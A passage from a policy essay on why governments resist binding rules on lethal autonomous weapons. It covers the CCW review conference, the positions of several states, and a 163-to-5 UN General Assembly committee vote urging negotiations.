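Hardly any government openly rejects human control. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia's representative told a meeting in September that human control was an important part of complying with the law, but that each state should decide what form it takes. Much of the dispute is therefore about who sets the standard and whether it is binding.

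The objection of principle did not stop the talks either. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have forced governments to take a position on that objection, or at least on something close to it. But the experts' report contained no such ban, and even Human Rights Watch, which wants one, was willing to defer it until negotiations began.

Military advantage explains more of the resistance to binding rules. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a briefing from the Finnish research institute FIIA, great powers want to avoid restrictions while they compete with one another, and they put innovation, military advantage and status first. Stanciuc reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, the month before the conference. She also named Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel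 among the countries that diplomats said had resisted binding rules.

These governments give other reasons. The United States argued before the conference that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. It added that governments could apply a non-binding document at once and update it as the technology changed. Russia also claims that the weapons have humanitarian advantages. Japan's government stressed in 2024 that any rules need the countries with the most advanced technology to take part. Japan has China, Russia and North Korea as neighbours, so it would understandably not want to be bound alone.

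The humanitarian argument should be taken seriously because Arkin also makes it. But a government that expected its weapons to be accurate and dependable would lose little by promising that they would be, and Russia resisted even that promise. Russia may only have feared that vague wording would give other countries grounds to accuse it. Governments' behavior is therefore fairly strong evidence, but not proof, that military advantage is their main motive. Perfect alignment would not remove this motive, because a weapon that never failed would be more useful to an army than the weapons of 2026, and the army would probably be even less willing to give it up.

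Supporters of a treaty could avoid the veto by negotiating outside the CCW, as Løvold thinks they now must. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5 to urge the CCW's parties to move towards negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China was one of nine countries that abstained. Governments made the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines outside the CCW, without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty could ban autonomous weapons that target people, because its supporters would not need Russian or American consent. But it would bind only the countries that joined, and those most likely to send a drone after the fighter on the mountain track would probably not join.
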